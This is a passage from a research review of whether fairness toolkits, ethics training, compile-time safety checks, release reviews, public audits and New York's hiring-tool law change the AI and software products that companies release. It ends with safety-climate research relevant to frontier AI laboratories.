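Code shows use more directly than interviews do. Das and colleagues searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries. In March 2025, two searches, one for lines that import a library and one for the libraries' names, found a total of 1,885 projects. After filtering, 204 remained, about 11%.

The researchers filtered out projects that mentioned a library only in a comment or imported it without using it. They found these by analysing the structure of each program to check whether it called the library. They then removed by hand any project that used an unrelated library with the same name. They also excluded projects that had a single contributor and dealt with a real-world problem, because they regarded these projects as private.

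Of the 204 projects, 144 (71%) were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials, and 60 addressed a real-world problem, such as credit approval. The last filter inflates the share of learning projects, because it removed one-person projects only if they had a practical purpose. However, "real-world" describes a project's subject and doesn't mean that anyone released the model. One of the examples, on the use of force by London's police, is in a repository whose name looks like a university module code.

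Even the 60 practical projects made limited use of the libraries. Das and colleagues found that 83% used supporting functions, such as counts of false positives, and only 17% directly applied a measure that compares groups. Some of the others may have made the comparison in their own code. None used the libraries' measures for individuals or for subgroups. A model can treat a subgroup such as older women badly even if its results look fair for women and for older people separately. The number of projects grew over time, but so did machine learning on GitHub overall, so toolkits may not have become more popular relative to other software.

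The search could cover only public code, so it missed private repositories such as those where banks keep their loan models. A company's own fairness tests also may not use any of the 13 libraries. The 204 projects are therefore a poor guide to how much companies use these libraries, which could be much more or much less. A company can run the same kind of search on its own code. It should check whether engineers call the library on the version they release, since a test on an early prototype is weak evidence about the final model.

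### From a toolkit to a fairer product

Using a fairness library doesn't guarantee a fairer product, because its methods for reducing bias can fail. In *Fairea* (2021), Hort and colleagues found that such methods were ineffective in a significant number of cases, according to *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025).

None of the studies of toolkit use described here compared the products of teams that used a toolkit with those of teams that didn't. The studies measured what people did in a session, what they said in interviews and surveys, or which functions their code called. A simple comparison of products could mislead, because the teams that choose to use a toolkit may be the most careful ones or may already suspect a problem.

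### Abandoned projects

A toolkit can help only while it works with the rest of a team's software. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) classified 32.2% of open-source fairness projects as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived (closed to changes by their owner), and found that 53% became inactive within three years. The paper gives the number of projects as 50, 61 or 62 in different places, so the percentages are approximate. The study of fairness interventions by Mim, Zohra and colleagues also found that about a third were active, but the papers share two authors and their lists of tools overlap, so it isn't independent confirmation.

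An inactive library may still calculate an approval ratio correctly until the team updates Python or another package and the fairness test stops working. An engineer with a release due may find it easier to delete the test than to repair it. Fairlearn and AIF360 were among the active projects, and projects from industry were generally better maintained than those from universities or individuals. A company that chooses a less popular toolkit should name someone to maintain the test.

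### Toolkits for generative models

Most toolkits suit systems that produce a decision or a number. IBM advises using AIF360 only when a system allocates something or assesses risk and the groups being compared are well defined. A lender that uses a language model to approve or reject applications can use such a toolkit, because calculating the fairness measures requires only the decisions, the outcomes and each applicant's group.

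A chatbot that advises borrowers is much harder to test. It can give many different replies to the same question, often with no single correct one, and the company may not know which groups its users belong to. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners struggle to define what fair output from a generative model would be. Those who work on chatbots want to test whole conversations for problems such as invented facts, an inappropriate tone or emotional manipulation, but standard fairness libraries mostly can't do this.

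Of the 62 tools that Mim and colleagues examined, 52 supported models that sort cases into categories, and only 10 supported language models or other text processing. The supply of tools for language models was growing, though. LangTest, a library for testing these models, attracted far more activity in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. Another tool, Farsight, helps people identify possible harms while they are still building a prototype. Its designers developed it with 10 industry practitioners. These figures cover tools available by 2024, and there are probably more for language models now.

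Companies also have fewer ways to fix a generative model if they didn't train it. A lender that rents a language model for a chatbot usually can't change the original training by reweighting the data or adding a constraint. It can still test the chatbot by sending the same question twice and changing only the borrower's sex, much as Cowgill's team did with job candidates. If the answers differ, the lender can change its instructions to the model, filter the replies, choose another supplier or stop the chatbot from answering questions about credit.

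## Why trained engineers may still be unable to change a release

An engineer who discovers that her company's chatbot gives women worse loan advice than it gives men still needs someone to agree to a fix, pay for it and perhaps delay the launch. Most evidence about what happens next comes from interviews, which give one side of each disagreement. The people who agree to be interviewed usually care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

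### Fairness work in people's spare time

For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave fairness none. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward fairness work, which they often did in their own time. Teams looked for security flaws in advance but often learned about unfairness from customers or the press.

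About 31% of the survey's respondents said their team had found a potential fairness problem, and 21% said it had tried to fix one. So perhaps a third of the teams that found a problem never tried to fix it, although some respondents may have skipped the second question and some problems may have turned out harmless.

Support from managers would not have solved everything. Customers of one image-captioning system complained that it misidentified celebrities from certain countries. A developer explained that the team needed more photographs, but nobody on it could check them because nobody knew what Taiwanese celebrities looked like. Other teams wasted time and money on fixes that didn't work. These people didn't know how to fix such problems even though they were probably unusually keen to, since Holstein and colleagues recruited partly from teams whose products had received bad press.

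*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people in 19 organisations whose work involved responsible AI. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. Companies mostly acted under outside pressure, so some practitioners got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

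A good ethics course would probably produce more of these volunteers. Their employers would benefit, but the work would stop whenever the volunteers ran out of spare time or changed jobs. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations by October 2020.

### Colleagues who agree and then launch anyway

Some companies now pay people to promote ethics. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done this work at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

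According to ethics staff, most engineers and product managers said they were happy to help, but often didn't carry out recommendations that would delay a launch. Leaders set launch dates partly to satisfy investors, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were hardest to make. Several interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage.

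Companies also judged staff on figures such as revenue or monthly users. One intern worked on slowing down parts of a platform to reduce harm. To persuade the company, his team had to show that doing nothing would lose it more money than slowing those parts down, and he never saw anyone produce such evidence. The company didn't require similar proof that its existing design was safe. He also had three bosses in three months, and frequent reorganisations like this broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done.

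Some interviewees made more progress by changing how they described their work. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Engineers could learn this approach on a course, but it works only when the fairer product is also better for the business.

People who pressed harder took personal risks. One man had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to find a serious fault close to a launch and would have had no whistleblower protection. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, the first author of the paper that proposed datasheets, who left Google in 2020. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes her departure as a firing while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said that individual staff had moved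 into product teams.

These accounts are typical of the more than 120 papers in the review by Deng and colleagues that report that responsible AI gets low priority. Product teams often set the schedules and budgets for staff who check for bias, which leaves them time only for superficial tests. Companies assign engineers to the main model first, which leaves few for fairness testing, and they hire too few designers, user researchers and policy specialists. The people who do this work often take on tasks outside their jobs, and many burn out. Start-ups have even less time and money for this work because they are trying to survive.

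A count of papers can't show how many releases these problems affected. Many participants also worked on responsible AI, and people in most jobs think their own work deserves more staff. But the reports of specific launches that went ahead without a proper test are harder to dismiss.

### What happened to engineers' concerns

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied engineers whose jobs mostly had nothing to do with ethics. They surveyed 115 people in 2022 about their past ethical concerns with software, whether or not it used AI, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). A course on measuring bias would have done little for most of these engineers.

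The outcome depended heavily on how much of the company's business the engineer was questioning:

| Objection to | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A safety error in software that simulated construction cranes | The company investigated and traced it to a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance | The client refused a fix, and the engineer resigned |
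| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain | The engineer resigned and doubted that the project went ahead |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The same engineer reported both the crane error and the insurance problem. He suggested that the insurance software answer "maybe" for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. This is only one man's account of two jobs, but he noticed the problem in both and had a workable remedy in the second, so a course could hardly have helped him there.

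Another engineer's manager wanted an app to track workers' locations, even though most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching off tracking whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings but rejected the change as too much work.

Some engineers did change a system. One refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. A researcher who worried about surveillance argued that his team was too understaffed to build software that identifies people, and persuaded his employer to build an easier system that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Others resisted quietly, including one who deliberately built a poor tool for getting past spam filters.

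Engineers found it easier to object if they had savings or nobody to support. One interviewee pointed out that people on American work visas who lose their jobs may have to leave the country if they don't quickly find new ones. Training can't remove that risk, so two engineers who learned the same amount from a course may act very differently.

The participants volunteered because they had had a concern, so Widder and colleagues can't say how common such concerns are. A 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo gives some idea. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position. Both findings are consistent with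 many engineers noticing problems and fewer acting on them, though some may have felt regret only after the release, when it was too late to change it.

### Product managers also say they lack authority

Engineers and ethics staff often say that the product manager decides. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) asked product managers how they used generative AI in their own work and in the products they were building. The researchers interviewed 25 managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in several countries.

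The managers saw themselves as guardrails who upheld whatever standards their leaders had set, not as gatekeepers who could decide on ethical grounds whether a product went ahead. Many were unsure what responsible AI required of them, and responsibility for it was spread so widely that nobody clearly owned it. They could take some low-effort steps without special support, such as reviewing outputs with their team or protecting private data. More demanding steps, such as an audit, a bias test or a delayed release, required backing and incentives from the company.

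Commitment from leaders and company principles went with far more action, making some practices up to 14 times more likely. Smith and colleagues used logistic regression, which compares odds, so the real difference in how many managers act is probably smaller than that figure suggests. As an invented example, suppose 20% of managers without committed leaders run audits. Their odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 14 gives odds of 3.5, which corresponds to

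3.5 / (1 + 3.5) ≈ 78%.

That is about four times as many managers, which would still be a very large difference. But the researchers surveyed people only once and relied on their accounts of their own conduct. Companies with committed leaders may also have more money and stricter regulators, and a manager who runs audits may be more likely to notice that leaders support them.

Engineers point to product managers, and product managers point to senior leaders. One director in the study by Ali and colleagues said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because ethical issues "rarely surface" in a well-managed company, but academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

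### Growing awareness and new jobs

There is also evidence of progress. According to Deng and colleagues, studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who didn't think fairness or explainability was relevant to their work. In more recent studies, even people without a responsible-AI job can usually explain why responsible AI matters. A larger share of practitioners considered fairness important in a survey published in 2024 than in the 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, though the two surveys recruited different kinds of people. Companies have also created responsible-AI jobs for engineers, designers and policy analysts.

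Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. Practitioners with little experience of responsible AI and those with a lot both felt that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. However, all 26 were three years further into their careers, and senior staff may hear more about ethics because they attend more of the meetings where it comes up. Their memories of 2020 may also have changed after three years of news about AI. Even if people do take ethics more seriously, they may not have time to act on it. Deng and colleagues list Vaast's study among those in which practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their ethics work into a box-ticking exercise.

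It is also unclear how much of this awareness came from training. Practitioners often said they first took an interest because of a new company policy or a law, such as the European Union's data protection regulation.

New specialists don't necessarily change products either. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites earlier research on privacy professionals, whose work often satisfied regulators on the surface without meaningfully protecting consumers. Specialists may even give engineers a reason to do less. In the interviews by Ali and colleagues, some product teams treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, although only the teams understood the model. Similarly, in the survey experiment described earlier, programmers had weaker intentions to act if they had read that bias was a job for others.

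None of these studies tested the products. An evaluator could check whether a product had changed by running its 2020 and 2023 versions on the same cases and comparing the errors for each group. An improvement would show that the company had shipped something different, though the cause might be better data or a new law rather than training.

### Are companies the obstacle, or is it a lack of skill?

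The simplest explanation for what participants said in these interviews is that they are right, and companies stop trained people from acting. If so, company records should contain many sound proposals that managers refused. Another course would also change little, and giving engineers more time and authority would improve releases even without training.

But practitioners may also blame their employer for gaps in their own skill, because it is easier to say that a manager refused a fix than to admit not knowing how to make one. If lack of skill is the main problem, we would expect engineers to fail to fix faults even when they have time and nobody overrules them, and many rejected proposals to be vague or wrong. Training in how to fix faults should then improve releases without any change in the company.

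There is good reason to doubt what people say about their own failures. The students said they would have done better for a real employer, but the results from freelancers in the password experiment largely disproved this. Practitioners in one study also misused fairness toolkits, and most of the engineers in Cowgill's experiment failed to follow guidance on biased data, although no manager was stopping them in either study.

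Engineers also have some freedom they may not be using. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) gives the example of a team told to keep birds off a property. The manager sets the goal and leaves the method to the engineers, who usually have little training in ethics. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, and concluded that engineers need both ethical and technical skills. This is weak evidence, since the sample was small and only about a quarter of those surveyed worked on both software and AI.

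A lack of skill can't explain the insurance or tracking cases, assuming the engineers described them accurately. They had specific remedies, and the tracking engineer's manager even agreed with him about the problem. Equally, an uncooperative company can't explain why people fail in a laboratory. Both problems are therefore real, and the review by Deng and colleagues shows that researchers often find them together. Since more than 120 of its 161 papers report each one, at least

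121 + 121 − 161 = 81

papers must report both, which is half of the total. Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025), in *Brokering Ethics*, likewise found that users of a data-ethics tool had too little guidance and also had to overcome barriers in their organisations, so the results depended heavily on individual effort.

The two problems can also cause each other. Engineers who are given no time for fairness work have no chance to get better at it, so an engineer who blames her employer for her lack of skill may be right. And a manager who has received several vague warnings may ignore a good one later.

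An experiment could show which problem matters more in a particular company. It would randomly assign teams to receive training, extra time with the authority to delay a release, both, or neither, and then count how many known faults each team fixed before release. As an invented example, suppose a fault gets fixed only if the team has the skill to fix it and the company allows the fix. Each measure raises the chance of its own condition to 80%:

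| Starting chances | Neither | Training only | Time and authority only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 80%, permission 10% | 8% | 8% | 64% | 64% |
| Skill 10%, permission 80% | 8% | 64% | 8% | 64% |
| Skill 28%, permission 28% | 8% | 22% | 22% | 64% |

All three companies fix 8% of their faults at first and 64% with both measures. They differ only in the groups that receive one measure, so someone who looked only at a company's current record, or introduced both measures at once, couldn't tell them apart. In the third company, detecting the rise from 8% to 22% would take about 100 faults in each group, before adjusting for faults that come from the same team.

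A company with too few teams for this could collect the fixes that engineers proposed and managers refused over the past year. Outside experts who don't know why each fix was refused could judge whether it would have worked. If most of the fixes were sound, the company should change how it decides on releases before it buys another course; otherwise, it should start with training. The records will miss fixes that engineers never proposed because they expected a refusal, so someone outside the engineers' chain of command should also ask them about these in confidence.

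## Changing releases through defaults, reviews and outside audits

If managers refuse sound fixes, a company can change how it builds and releases software instead of buying another training course. It can prompt engineers at the right moment, make the safe option the default, or give experts the power to block a release. Outsiders can also test its products and publish the results. Researchers have measured how some of these changes affect released products, but hardly any studies of training have done so.

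### A prompt before release

Android apps need permission to use sensitive parts of a phone, such as the contacts or the camera. In August 2017, Google Play, Google's app shop, began warning developers whose apps asked for unusual permissions. Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* that software uses each app's description and users' browsing to find 150 to 200 similar apps. If fewer than 1% of them ask for the same permission (3% since September 2018), the developer sees a warning among the results of Google's automatic tests. Google adds in the warning that unnecessary requests can affect the app's visibility in the shop, which gives developers a commercial reason to respond, but they can ignore it.

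By February 2019 Google had sent warnings about permissions to the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59% of those apps had dropped at least one permission. But developers removed only 20% of the permissions that the warnings named. Most of the permissions they removed were ones the warnings had not named, which they may have reconsidered because of the warning or dropped for unrelated reasons.

Peddinti and colleagues compared the warned apps with two other groups:

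| | Apps that removed a permission | Permissions removed per app |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual permissions, warning | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, no warning | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permissions, no warning | 9% | 0.3 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, and it suggests that the warning led the developers of about 14 in every 100 apps to remove something. But Google didn't choose at random whom to warn. It sends test results to developers who submit their apps for testing, and the developers in the middle row don't receive them. Developers who test their apps may be more careful, or may update them more often and so have more chances to drop a permission.

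Developers also removed about one more permission per app from the warned apps than from the apps in the middle row, although warnings had named only 0.3 of the permissions removed per app. Either the warning led developers to review all their permissions, or these developers would have removed more anyway. Google, where all the researchers worked, could have tested which explanation was right by withholding the warning from a random tenth of the apps.

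The prompt still relies on the developer's judgement. Developers removed camera access from only 7% of the apps that triggered a warning about it, and many of the rest may have needed it. To judge whether an app needs access, a developer must know what every part of the app does, including code that other people wrote. The prompt also uses other apps as a guide to what is necessary, so if most torch apps ask for the user's location, no torch app's developer is warned about it.

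A lender could build a similar prompt for engineers to give a reason whenever they use a variable that few of the lender's other models use. A course could teach engineers how to answer it.

### Making a flaw hard to write

Cross-site scripting is a common security flaw that lets an attacker run a program in another visitor's browser. For example, a search page might repeat a visitor's search terms in a way that lets the browser run them as code. An attacker can then hide a program in a link to that page. When someone follows the link, the program runs and can read that person's private data on the site.

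Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), explain how Google makes this mistake difficult. A developer might write this line of JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages:

```
document.write(html);
```

It adds the text in `html` to the page, along with any program hidden in it. Google's compiler, which checks code before developers can add it to the company's products, rejects the line. The developer has to write something like this instead:

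```
safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(html));
```

The `sanitize` command strips out anything that could run as a program and marks the result as safe. The `safeDocumentWrite` command accepts only text with that mark, so code that skips the first step doesn't compile. Google's tools also try to suggest a correction alongside the error message. A developer can therefore avoid the flaw without understanding the attack.

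One of Google's most actively developed web applications had 10 reported flaws of this kind in the year before its team adopted the method, 2 in the year of the change and 1 in the year after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 10 to 1 (*p* ≈ .01). But this was a single product with an unusually committed team, and the year before the change may have been particularly bad. The number of reports also depends on how hard people look for flaws.

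Google's longer record is more convincing. Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) reports that large applications such as Gmail each had tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year around 2014. Kern's *Safe Coding* (2025) reports that hundreds of applications built with the safe commands now average less than one reported flaw a year combined. Google's own engineers supplied all these figures, and the company introduced other protections over the same period. However, cross-site scripting was still second on an industry list of the most dangerous software weaknesses in 2023, so a general improvement in web security probably doesn't explain Google's results.

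Before this, the usual remedy was to teach developers complicated rules for handling untrusted text. Even experienced developers who understood the rules sometimes slipped, because a large program has so many places where they apply. As an invented example, suppose a program has 1,000 such places and its developers handle each one correctly 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one flaw is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

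Even an excellent course that halved the rate of mistakes would reduce this only to about 39%. Kern argues that developers also learn more from an error message than from a one-off course, because the message appears when they need it and they can't forget it. No experiment has compared the two. Even so, a company that wants to prevent this flaw should probably pay for safer tools before a course.

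The tools still require expertise, but from far fewer people. A small team of security engineers at Google maintains them for many thousands of developers. Switching to the tools also takes work. The team that cut its flaws from 10 to 1 spent about a year rewriting old code. Developers across the company asked many questions during a campaign to clean up such code in October 2018, but afterwards they asked about one a week, while making roughly 10,000 changes involving JavaScript in that time.

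This method works because experts can state the rule precisely enough for a computer to check it. Password storage is similar. If the freelancers in the password experiment had used a tool that applied bcrypt automatically, they would have had no reason to try Base64.

Fairness is harder to build into a tool. A lender's modelling software could calculate each group's rejection rate whenever an engineer trains a model, but someone would still have to choose the right measure and decide how large a gap to accept. The lender could also supply representative training data by default, since flawed data caused most of the bias in Cowgill's experiment. Engineers would still need training for the decisions the lender can't settle in advance.

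### Reviews that can block a release

Developers at Google occasionally need a command that the compiler rejects. They can ask for an exemption, and a security expert then checks that no safe command would do the job and that the code is clearly secure. Without the expert's approval, the code doesn't compile and can't ship. This makes the review a release gate, a review that a system must pass before it can move to the next stage. *An Overview of Google's Commitment to Secure by Design* (Google, 2024) describes a similar review for developers who want to change important safe settings.

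Between October 2018 and February 2019, the experts received fewer than eight requests a week on average, at a company with tens of thousands of engineers. They approved many of the early requests immediately, because developers were mostly tidying up old code. Later they approved, sent back and rejected requests in roughly equal numbers, so the review changed what some developers did. In 2021 the review still covered fewer than one in 1,000 changes to JavaScript code.

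The experts have time to read the code properly because the safe commands handle almost everything else. If a company sent every AI release to a committee, its reviewers would have much less time for each one and might have to rely on the developers' descriptions, as ING's risk team largely does.

Google's review covers pieces of code. Outside the frontier laboratories, companies seldom publish how often their reviewers delay or refuse a whole AI product. Anyone judging such a review would need to know how many releases the reviewers delayed, changed or refused in the past year, and who can overrule them. If they have never refused a release, teams may be preparing very well, or the reviewers may have no real power. The company could investigate by checking whether approved releases later had faults that the reviewers should have seen.

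Who decides that a system needs a review also matters. Google's compiler detects a forbidden command without the developer reporting it, but no compiler can detect that a loan model uses an unfair target. A company may therefore have to rely on teams to report that their own systems are risky, and a team with a deadline has a reason to say its system isn't. The company could fully review a random sample of the systems that teams rated low-risk and count the problems the teams had missed or left out.

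A review with the power to block a release can make ethics and safety training more useful by giving engineers some of the authority they otherwise lack. If a manager rejects a fix as too much work, the engineer can reply that the release won't pass without it. She still needs to recognise the fault and propose a remedy, and the reviewers need to know more than she does. Ethics staff complained that teams came to them only after training a model, so a lender should review the choice of target and inputs before training begins, and the finished model before launch.

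### Naming companies in public

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that classify people in photographs as male or female. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. They published the results in February 2018 and named the companies as IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which makes Face++. The services made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to almost 35%, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

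Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Service | In the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | No data | 31.4% |
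| Kairos | No | No data | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates also fell, so the improvement for darker-skinned women did not come from doing worse on everyone else.

The missing figures for 2017 weaken the comparison, because Amazon and Kairos may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. But their 2018 results resembled the other three companies' results before the audit, as we would expect if publicity caused the improvement. According to *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon also released an update after being named in an audit, which supports the same explanation.

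*Saving Face* also suggests that companies may fix only what auditors test. Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps between groups when guessing gender, the task that public audits had covered. Small gaps on one task don't guarantee small gaps on others. In 2019 a US government study tested whether 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

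These companies evidently had engineers who could make large improvements within months. The audit probably changed their priorities more than their skills, although it also revealed a problem they may not have measured. Microsoft and IBM both emphasised better training data. IBM later built a collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr, without asking them. An engineer with ethics training might have objected to using people's faces this way, even to make a system fairer.

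Outside audits also require skilled auditors. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the guesses to which its software assigned a confidence score of at least 99%. A customer who didn't know this could easily have thought that IBM had almost solved the problem.

Auditors also need access to the product. Anyone could pay to send photographs to these services, but outsiders usually can't test a lender's loan model this way. A law can require companies to pay for audits of such systems, and New York City has tried this with software that helps employers choose staff.

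### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which works like the approval ratio in the loan example. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as a comparison of each group with the most successful one. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one well below four-fifths, keep using the tool and still comply.

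Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, because some employers may not use such tools and the law gives employers a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs counts.

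The city's inspectors had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called their enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The inspectors had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a copy of the Comptroller's newsletter on the site 100 Percent Bronx (2025). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city has since promised to look for violations more actively.

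None of these counts measures whether the hiring tools became fairer. Some employers may have fixed or abandoned a tool to avoid publishing a bad result. Tools with published audits also probably score better than the average tool, because an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* found that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits, so they can't put much pressure on employers.

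The law also leaves difficult technical decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Training could help auditors make these decisions and help inspectors recognise tools that employers haven't disclosed. It could also teach staff who buy hiring software what to ask the supplier.

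A course for engineers would do little about an employer that decides it is exempt from New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and did the testing themselves, whereas in New York the employer decides whether the law applies and hires the auditor. The city could partly fix this by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses such a tool. An employer that uses one could then no longer avoid the law by staying silent, and inspectors would have a statement to check.

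## Building safety culture in a frontier AI laboratory

Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, make many important decisions before any outsider can test the result. What they ship therefore depends heavily on how their staff act when a safety concern would delay the work. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how they act in those situations. Factories have tried to improve their safety culture for decades, and a few researchers have tested such attempts in controlled experiments.

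### What a safety climate survey measures

Researchers can't observe a culture directly, so they usually survey employees about safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much the organisation really values safety. Almost everyone agrees that safety matters in general, so good survey questions are about what happens when safety conflicts with speed. Engineers at a laboratory might rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that "my manager would delay a launch to investigate a strange test result".

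A team's average score can hide disagreement, so researchers also check whether its members give similar answers. A common measure of agreement on one question is

*r* = 1 − *s*² / 2,

where *s*² is the variance of the team's answers and 2 is the variance that random answers on a five-point scale would have. Suppose five engineers on one team answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3, and five on another answer 2, 5, 5, 3 and 5. Both teams average 4. But the variance is 0.5 in the first team and 2 in the second, so *r* is 0.75 in the first and 0 in the second. The second team has no shared climate, and two of its members doubt that their manager would delay anything.

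Safety climate scores for individual teams matter because supervisors in the same company differ. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that a company's overall safety climate was related to workers' behaviour only through the climate of their own group. These data are correlational, but they suggest that a chief executive's speech about safety will achieve little if the person who sets a team's deadlines ignores it.

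*Workplace Safety*, a meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues (2009), found that a group's safety climate was more strongly associated with accidents and injuries than any other factor it compared. However, workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt will probably rate their employer lower on safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues (2010), found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than climate predicted injuries. A laboratory that has been lucky so far might therefore get a good safety climate score without being especially careful.

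### Zohar's experiments with supervisors

Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, tested whether companies can change their safety climate by changing how supervisors treat safety. In the experiment, reported in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), interviewers repeatedly asked workers about their recent dealings with their supervisor and counted how many concerned safety. Each week the supervisors saw their own results, which showed how they ranked safety against speed and schedules. Their section managers saw the same results and used them to tell the supervisors that safety was a high priority.

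Supervisors who received this feedback talked about safety more often, while those in the control groups did not. In the feedback groups, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and climate scores rose. Workers' behaviour changed even though the programme targeted their supervisors. The supervisors may have changed because they learned something about themselves or because their own boss was watching, and the experiment can't separate the two. A company that copies the feedback without involving the supervisors' boss may get a smaller effect.

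*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) presents three intervention studies. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) describes a shorter, cheaper experiment, which randomly assigned supervisors to receive two individual feedback sessions or none. Seven to nine workers per supervisor reported what the supervisor had said in their most recent conversation. The feedback showed supervisors how far they addressed safety and productivity together instead of talking only about output.

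The experiment covered 14 groups with feedback and 14 without. Graduate students ran the feedback sessions, using bar charts of data that undergraduates had collected. Safety climate and teamwork improved in the feedback groups, and so did the results of safety audits by two experts who didn't know which groups had received feedback. The audits are the best evidence, because workers' answers can change just from the attention they receive. Workers in the control groups also reported safer behaviour by the end, which Zohar (2014) attributes to the project's methods. Repeated questions about safety may have made people more careful.

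Few researchers have tried to change safety climate. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn list eight earlier intervention studies, three of them by Zohar and co-authors, and note that most focused on how supervisors deal with employees. A laboratory therefore has better evidence for changing what its managers talk about than for any broader culture programme.

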